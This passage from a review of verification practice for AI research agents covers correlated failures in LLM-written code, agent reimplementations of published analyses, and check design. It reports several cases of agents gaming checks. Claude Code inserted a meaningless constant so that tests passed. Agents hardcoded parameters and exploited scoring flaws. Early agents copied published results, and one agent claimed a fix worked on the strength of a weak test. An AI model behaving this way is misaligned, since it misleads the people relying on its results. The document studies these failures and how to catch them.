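| Average failures of a three-version majority | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but groups of three agent programs failed more than three times as often as groups of three student programs. One widely shared mistake seems to account for nearly all of this. Eighteen versions failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and the published counts are consistent with all 18 failing on the same 419 inputs. About 31% of random groups of three contain at least two of these versions, so their majority vote is wrong on all 419 inputs.

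The mistake affected two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't.

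Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The choice of agent mattered more in one respect, because none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed. Any one of them would have done better than a vote among three randomly chosen programs, though nobody could have known this before the test.

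Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition was hard, but it doesn't seem ambiguous. Another condition was ambiguous because it didn't specify how to measure an angle, and two valid methods gave different answers in borderline cases. The experiment covers only one problem. Its specification has been public for decades, so some models may have learned the same wrong solution from their training data.

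### Do different models make different mistakes?

A month later, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had 12 language models write programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. They discarded every program that failed any of three basic tests and examined how the remaining programs failed.

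If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, independence predicts

E = FᵢFⱼ / T

shared failures. Two programs that each fail two of ten tests should share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two, the overlap is 3 standard deviations above the expected value. Across all pairs, the average was 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts.

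The formula assumes all tests are equally difficult, which they aren't, so part of the overlap could come from hard tests instead of shared mistakes. To check, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. They also found the opposite problem, in which programs failed different tests because of the same mistake. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake. These programs determined how values were connected on a grid from totals such as the grid's size, without using the values' positions.

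The results suggest how an agent should choose its second programmer:

- A different model helps most. When three programs from the same model voted, they achieved 27% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from at least two models.
- A different programming language helps somewhat, with 44% instead of 37%.
- A different prompt hardly helps, even one that asks for an unconventional solution.

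Voting helped only a little, raising the share of problems solved correctly from 88% for single programs to 90% for three and 91% for five. The best pair of models reached 97%, just below the 98% that the strongest model, GPT-OSS, achieved alone. But these figures leave out another benefit of comparing two programs, which is that the agent can use a disagreement to decide where to look for a fault. If a strong and a weak model disagree, the agent can investigate instead of taking a vote.

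None of the 12 models was among the strongest of its time, and the stronger ones had failures that overlapped less with those of other models. For the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the overlap averaged only 0.80 standard deviations above the level expected under independence. Pairing newer models may therefore give more independent programs, though programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

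### Rebuilding published analyses without the code

Research papers rarely give specifications as precise as those of contest problems. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., April 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild the analyses in 48 economics and political science papers. Human checkers had already confirmed that the original code reproduced each paper's results.

The experiment had four steps:

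1. A language model extracted the method from the paper and emptied the numbers out of its tables.
2. An agent received the method, the data and the empty tables, but not the paper, its results or its code. It wrote a Python program to fill in each table.
3. Ordinary code compared the new numbers with the published ones.
4. Another agent, which could see both programs, looked for the cause of each difference.

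The isolation in the second step was necessary because, in early versions, agents that could see the results often copied them. The final version also checked for forbidden files and for numbers typed directly into the code.

The team tested seven combinations of a model and an agent program. Most comparisons were of regression coefficients, which estimate how strongly one quantity changes with another. Of the coefficients that the agents produced, 78% to 91% had the same sign as in the paper. Always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode program, came within 2% of the published value for 43% of coefficients, and over 80% of its values fell within the original 95% confidence interval. These figures exclude coefficients that an agent failed to produce. If those count as failures, 51% to 75% of signs were right.

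The most common cause of the differences that the fourth step could explain was the paper itself, which had left out a detail or described something that the original code didn't do. Mistakes by the agents came second, and the rest included missing data and errors in extracting the method. The attributions are uncertain, since a language model made them, but the examples are convincing. One paper didn't mention that its data used the code 200 for Democrats. Two agents followed the paper's description, but one guessed 100 and the other guessed 200, and the second got closer to the published results.

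Some large differences weren't errors in either analysis. For instance, the original might report dollars while the data were in cents, and the comparison didn't always correct for this.

Results also varied when the same agent repeated a reconstruction. Two of the agent systems each rebuilt 20 papers three times. The overall grade of a table usually changed by at most one step, but about half of the coefficients differed between two runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. The agent evidently filled gaps in the description differently each time. A research agent could use this variation by having several fresh sessions rebuild its analysis and checking which unstated choices change the answer.

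This is cheap enough to be practical. One attempt at a paper took 8 to 35 minutes on average and, where the cost was known, cost $0.93 to $7.54. The most accurate system was also the slowest and most expensive.

An earlier trial shows how quickly such work has changed, although its task was different. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), by Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, reports on a 2024 trial in which 103 teams tried to reproduce published results with access to the original code. Teams without AI succeeded 94% of the time, compared with only 37% for teams that left most of the work to ChatGPT.

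An agent that has its own work rebuilt also has to write the description, which can easily make the rebuild less independent. If it summarises its finished code, it may describe a bug as part of the method. For example, an instruction to "join the patient and medication files, keeping every row" would make a second programmer duplicate the same patients. The agent should write the description before the code, or take it from the original research plan.

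### A cosmology code with a meaningless constant

*Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) describes in unusual detail how an agent rebuilt a scientific program. Over 12 working days and 57 sessions, Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code as it wrote CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of code that predict how galaxies cluster. The reference was CLASS-PT, an established program written in C. The agent could read CLASS-PT's source code, so the reimplementation was not strictly independent, but it shows what can go wrong when an agent works towards agreement with a known answer.

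Before any code existed, Nguyen set up tests to compare each function with the reference. A shared log recorded what the agent had tried, for use in later sessions. Throughout, the agent had to test with several sets of cosmological parameters and could not use "fudge factors", numbers adjusted only to make a test pass.

Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten alone, including tables stored in the wrong order and a grid with the wrong spacing. In each case a test showed a clear discrepancy, and the agent compared intermediate values until it found the source. Two more were solved faster because Nguyen noticed that a number was the wrong size. The other three needed a physicist. This breakdown is partly from memory, because the log didn't always record who had proposed a fix.

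The biggest problem took up 33 sessions. Six of the nine curves the program had to produce were wrong by 8% to 86%. These six describe clustering as it appears when astronomers infer galaxies' distances from their speeds. Sound waves in the early universe left faint ripples in how galaxies are spread out, and the motion of matter later blurred them. The reference contains two methods, and the agent had copied the simpler one, which blurs the ripples equally in all directions. For these six curves, the blurring depends on the direction of view, so no choice of coefficients could have made them all correct. The agent kept adjusting coefficients anyway, and each change improved one curve and worsened another.

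Nguyen asked the agent to reconsider the whole design, without mentioning any physics, and the agent defended its approach. It switched to the other method only after Nguyen explained that the blurring depends on direction. It rewrote the code in a single session, and the errors fell to about 1% to 2%.

Two curves still failed the target of 1%. The agent traced the problem to this formula:

P(k) = P_smooth(k) + e^(−Σ²k²) (1 + Σ²k²) P_ripple(k),

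where k stands for the scale of the clustering, P_smooth and P_ripple are the smooth and rippled parts of the curve, and Σ² sets the amount of blurring. It added a constant, α, to scale the correction in brackets, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine curves within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, and the agent committed the change. It didn't consider this a fudge factor, because it saw α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

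Nguyen asked what α meant in the theory, or whether it came from the reference. The agent confirmed that α, which had been in the code for less than an hour, came from neither. The actual error was that this formula still blurred the ripples equally in all directions. Changing three lines fixed this, and all nine curves then passed without any adjusted constant.

A constant like this can pass when every test uses the same input, because it only has to match the correct formula at that one value. Suppose the correct factor is x², where x is some property of the universe, and every test uses x = 0.52. A constant of 0.27 then looks right, since 0.52² is about 0.27. At x = 0.6 the factor should be 0.36, so the constant is 25% too low. Scientists use such programs to find which of many possible universes fits the observations, so an error that changes with x could lead them to the wrong one. Testing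 at several values of x exposes the constant, unless the agent adjusts more constants until those tests pass too. Keeping some test values hidden from the agent until the end reduces that risk.

Tests with varied parameters were already running in this project, but Nguyen credits a simpler check with exposing α. Setting α to 0 pushed errors above 1% in curves that should have been correct without it, so the constant was compensating for a fault elsewhere. The paper doesn't explain why the varied tests didn't expose it. Perhaps they had not yet run on the new code, or their parameters were too similar to the original ones. An agent could run both checks whenever it adds a number to its code, and record where the number came from.

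## Which checks should an agent run first, and what should it do when results disagree?

An agent doesn't have time to run every check on every result. A known-answer test may take seconds, but rebuilding an analysis can take as long as the original work. Which checks to run depends on how likely a fault is, how often a check catches one, how often it raises a false alarm, and how much harm a wrong result would do.

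### What an alarm means

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured how common silent faults are in agents' everyday work. Suppose 2% of an agent's results are faulty. A check raises an alarm on 70% of the faulty results and, wrongly, on 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 results, 200 are faulty and 9,800 are sound:

- The check raises 140 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so an alarm means a fault 140/630, or 22%, of the time.
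- It passes 60 faulty results and 9,310 sound ones, so a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 2% to 60/9,370, or about 0.6%.

The check gives the right verdict on 94.5% of results, yet most of its alarms are false. An agent that threw away every result with an alarm would lose 490 good ones to get rid of 140 bad ones. In general,

P(fault | alarm) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of results that are faulty, s is the share of faults that the check catches, and f is its false alarm rate.

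When faults are rare, most of a check's alarms can be false. Dip and colleagues had a language model judge database replies with the help of consistency queries. It flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault and 13.9% of those without. At those rates, if 2% of replies were faulty, only about 11% of the judge's alarms would be correct.

If f is zero, however, every alarm means a fault, and some checks come close to this. Suppose an agent asks a catalogue how many of its samples are both human and from the liver. Code around the agent can also request the number of human samples that are not from the liver and the total number of human samples. The first two numbers must add up to the third. If the catalogue silently ignores the tissue filter, all three queries return the same number, say 120, and the check fails because the first two add up to 240. Such faults are common. Dip and colleagues sent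 slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 returned a plausible but wrong result for at least one of them, including a count that was 691 times too large.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that checks an agent's shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10% of valid ones. All the false alarms came from the check of a command's options. The checks of its syntax and of whether the requested program exists raised none, and caught half of the errors on their own. An agent can stop work when exact checks like these fail, and investigate further when other checks raise an alarm.

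An agent also shouldn't assume that every result has the same 2% chance of being faulty. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents search for better solutions to open problems. Of 39 runs that beat their starting solution, eight owed some or all of their gain to a flaw in the scoring that Ganesan later fixed. If 21% of an agent's apparent improvements are faulty, an alarm from the check in the example means a fault 78% of the time, and a result that passes still has a 7.5% chance of being faulty. An agent should therefore check its best results more thoroughly than the rest.

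### When a second check adds something

Suppose the agent runs a second check with the same rates. The table compares two extremes.

| Checks | Chance of a fault if all pass | Chance of a fault if all raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.6% | 22% |
| A second that errs independently of the first | 0.2% | 80% |
| A second that errs on exactly the same results | 0.6% | 22% |

Most real pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. For a persistent fault, two reruns on the same machine are close to the last row, while a rerun paired with a known-answer test is much closer to the middle row. Two checks that look different can also share a weakness, such as relying on the same truncated table.

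### What a check has to earn

A check is worth running if the harm it prevents exceeds its cost:

p × s × H > c + (ps + (1 − p)f) × I,

where H is the harm of an undetected fault, c is the cost of the check, and I is the cost of investigating an alarm. With the rates from the example, a check that costs $1 and alarms that cost $20 each to investigate, the right-hand side is $2.26. The check pays for itself if a wrong result would do more than about $160 of harm.

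A quick trial that the agent will soon discard may fall below that threshold, but a baseline for 200 later experiments probably doesn't, because a fault in it could spoil all 200.

The formula also suggests that if two checks look for the same faults and err independently, the agent should start with the one that catches more faults per dollar. Suppose one check costs $1 and catches 30% of faults, and another costs $10 and catches 70%. If the agent stops at the first alarm, checking a faulty result costs an average of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = $8 with the cheap check first, and 10 + 0.3 × 1 = $10.30 with the expensive one first. But most results are sound and go through both checks in either order, so the agent saves more by reserving expensive checks for results that matter.

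This leads to the following order:

| Order | Check | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known-answer tests of each tool and of the scoring code | Before the work starts, and after any change of version |
| 2 | Exact checks, such as impossible values, row counts and totals that must add up | On every result |
| 3 | A metamorphic relation or a control | On results that later steps rely on, and on any that look unusually good |
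| 4 | A second program or another platform, on a sample of the inputs | On results that will appear in the report |
| 5 | A reimplementation by a different model, and a person's review of the method | On the main conclusion |

The agent should keep a provenance record from the start, because it can't reconstruct one later. Reruns should be among the first checks if the hardware is unreliable or several processes write to the same files, and should come much later otherwise.

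This order is a proposal based on the arithmetic and on studies of single checks. No study has tested it as a whole.

### What to do when two results disagree

When a check raises an alarm or two results differ by more than the tolerance, the agent can proceed as follows:

1. Keep both results and build on neither.
2. Compare the inputs and settings, to make sure that the results should have matched.
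3. Shrink the input to the smallest case that still shows the disagreement.
4. Change one component at a time until the disagreement disappears.
5. Repair the cause, then repeat the measurement on the input that first showed the problem.
6. If the conflict remains, report it.

Suppose a classifier scores 81% on an old computer and 77% on a new one. The library version, the chip and the data file all differ. In this invented example, the agent tests them separately, with the same random seed throughout:

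| Library | Chip | Data file | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 81% |
| New | Old | Old | 81% |
| Old | New | Old | 81% |
| Old | Old | New | 77% |
| New | New | New | 77% |
| New | New | Old | 81% |

The data file accounts for the drop. The last row confirms this, since the score recovers when only the old file is restored on the new computer. If no single change had lowered the score, two of them would have been acting together, and the agent would have had to test pairs.

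The table doesn't show which score is right, because the new file may be a corrected version of the old one. If the smallest failing case has only a few rows, the agent can work out the correct answer by hand. It should not adjust one program until the numbers agree, which is how the meaningless constant got into CLAX-PT.

If the agent can't find the cause, it should report both numbers, list what it ruled out, and describe the conflict next to the result it affects. Agents rarely do this unprompted. When Dip and colleagues attached a warning to counts that had failed the consistency check, agents still gave a wrong answer in 70.1% of runs. Adding a short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2%, though the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Without the warning, a similar instruction had almost no effect.

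### A fix tested on the wrong document

*When Agents Implement Systems* (Madduru, 2026) describes a case in which Claude skipped the fifth step. Claude was building a system that splits documents into chunks, extracts information from them and stores it in a database. A user noticed that an 18-chunk document took 242 seconds to process. Claude found that the system was making its network calls one after another and changed the code to run several at once. It then tested the change on a smaller document and reported that the fix worked, without timing the original document again.

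The change was sensible and may well have worked, but a short time on a two-chunk document is weak evidence that it did unless the agent also times the old code on that document. If the time was spread evenly, each chunk took about 13 seconds, so even the old code would have finished two chunks in under half a minute. Such a small test would also miss problems that appear only with many chunks, such as a limit on simultaneous requests. A small input is useful for finding a cause, but the agent has to confirm the repair on the original input.

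Madduru describes another incomplete repair. A function returned the links between items in the database but left out some of the linked items, which crashed the program that drew them. After the repair, the same mistake appeared in a second place that offered the same function. Once an agent understands a fault, it should search the rest of its code for the same pattern.

### Do agents change their minds?

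This procedure assumes that an agent will give up a conclusion when the evidence goes against it. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents do this. The agents worked on problems in eight fields, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. A language model labelled each step in a sample of the runs as, for example, a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence or a change of belief. The sample contained 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

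In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained at least one piece of evidence that it didn't use. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26% of runs, and several independent tests supported the same hypothesis in only 7%.

The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent's first idea, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three out of four contradictions. The rate of unused evidence was highest in routine workflows, at 82%, where an unused result may be harmless, and lowest in tasks that required testing hypotheses, at 60%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all well behind current ones.

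Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looks more closely at contradictions. Agents used a simulated light detector in ice to find out whether the arrival times of photons can distinguish two particles, muons and electrons. In four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent reached a result that held up where it had tested it, but defended it with a claim that its own data contradicted. (The conference abstract of *Position* counts four of the eight. The full paper classes one Gemini run separately, because its result failed too.)

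Three of the Claude agents made the same mistake. They calculated what share of an event's photons arrived in roughly the first quarter of that event's duration. At 10 metres the share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so the agents concluded that electrons produce the sharper early flash. But electron events contained about eight times as many photons, usually including a few very late ones that made the event last longer, so its first quarter covered most of the light. The agents had the data to calculate the share in a fixed window of one nanosecond, but didn't. That share was higher for muons (37%) than for electrons (17%).

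In another set of runs, the prompt contained a false claim about the early flash, and all five agents tested and rejected it. One of them then chose a different measure, but tested its own reason for the choice less carefully than it had tested the prompt's claim. It said that muon light spreads over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table listed 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

Eulig proposes a simple check in which the agent uses its explanation to predict the result under a condition it did not use as evidence, such as another distance, and then tests that prediction. This check exposed four of the seven cases, and recalculating with the fixed window exposed the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the cases, so these results don't show how well the checks would work on new cases. The study is also small, and Eulig classified all the runs alone.

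Newer models still have related problems. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 98 tasks from real laboratory research. The agents often checked whether their code had run and the files existed, rather than whether the result made sense. One agent varied the precision settings of a simulation to show that the answer had settled. Several changes left the answer almost the same, but this could also mean that the settings had no effect, which the agent didn't rule out. The paper presents such cases as selected illustrations and doesn't report how common they are.

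### Agents that report their operators' mistakes

Ganesan's report is more encouraging. The system's agents, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5, reported several errors in the material they had received. Two told Ganesan that a checking program had crashed because someone had left placeholders in it. Another noticed that two files in a set of test problems were identical, which no error message would have revealed.

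But agents also exploited flaws in the scoring four times. One task was to build the smallest neural network that can add 10-digit numbers. An agent wrote four of its network's five parameters into the program as constants, so the scoring code counted only one. In a search for planets, an agent found that the scoring set no limit on credit for dips in starlight that occurred only once or twice, and submitted 279 of them. Both agents disclosed what they were doing, the first when asked about risks for reviewers and the second in its notebook. Ganesan therefore calls reading the notebooks a low-effort way to detect such problems, though it would not have worked for the other two cases.

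The most instructive error escaped everyone. In one run, the agents had to find a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts any list of 31 numbers, with as few comparisons as possible. The record was 180. The agent that set up the task entered the ends of the scoring range the wrong way round, so a network with x comparisons scored

(x − 175) / (186 − 175).

A poor network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. Automatic tests confirmed that the program counted comparisons correctly but did not check that better networks scored higher. A second agent, auditing the task, interpreted the scoring range as it was intended and gave the record's score as 0.545. The agent that wrote the final report noticed that the record had two different scores, 0.545 and 0.455, but did not find out why.

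Scoring two networks of different sizes would have exposed the fault at once. No agent found a network with 179 comparisons, so the error did no harm this time. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand in an earlier task.

### Who should decide whether a result is sound?

Some argue that agents should check their own work, since they know what they did and can investigate anything odd, while others argue that fixed code or people outside the agent's control should decide. The strongest evidence for outside control comes from Dip and colleagues, who kept the check the same and changed only who acted on it. When a judge saw the consistency results but could only advise the agent, 71.2% of answers were wrong. When the surrounding code blocked whatever the judge flagged, 6.1% were wrong. A version without a judge, which withheld every count that failed the exact check, reduced the figure to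 1.7%.

Blocking helps only if the judge has evidence, though. When the judge could not see the consistency results, 70.8% of answers were wrong even with blocking. The safeguard also works mainly by declining to answer. With faults in a quarter of the tasks, it answered 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong.

Checks written as fixed code catch only the faults their programmers anticipated. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested rules that check whether an agent used the required tools to extract data from technical documents. The rules caught all 50 planted failures, but in each one the agent had not used a required tool, which is exactly what the rules were written to detect. An agent that used every required tool on the wrong document would have passed.

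*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) combines the two approaches. Agents designed mechanical parts, and the surrounding code didn't accept a part as finished until the agent had seen measurements of the final version. The code didn't check those measurements against the specification, so the agent still had to. Agents that wrote a design in one attempt, without measurements, delivered a wrong part as finished in 14.1% of cases, compared with 3.2% for agents with the measurements and the rule. The rule contributed to this improvement. With the same measurements but the older, looser rule for claiming completion, agents delivered 14 wrong parts in 156 attempts instead of 5.

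These agents could judge their own work once something forced them to look at the right evidence. The outside check was also fallible, since 18 of 519 verdicts changed from pass to fail when Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their grading program.

The evidence favours dividing the work between fixed code, the agent and people. Fixed code should run the exact checks, hold back any result that fails them, and keep the scoring where the agent can't change it. The agent is better placed to propose further checks and trace the cause of a disagreement, which fixed code can't do. People should spend their limited time on the assumptions behind the checks, such as whether a higher or lower score is better, and on conflicts the agent couldn't resolve.
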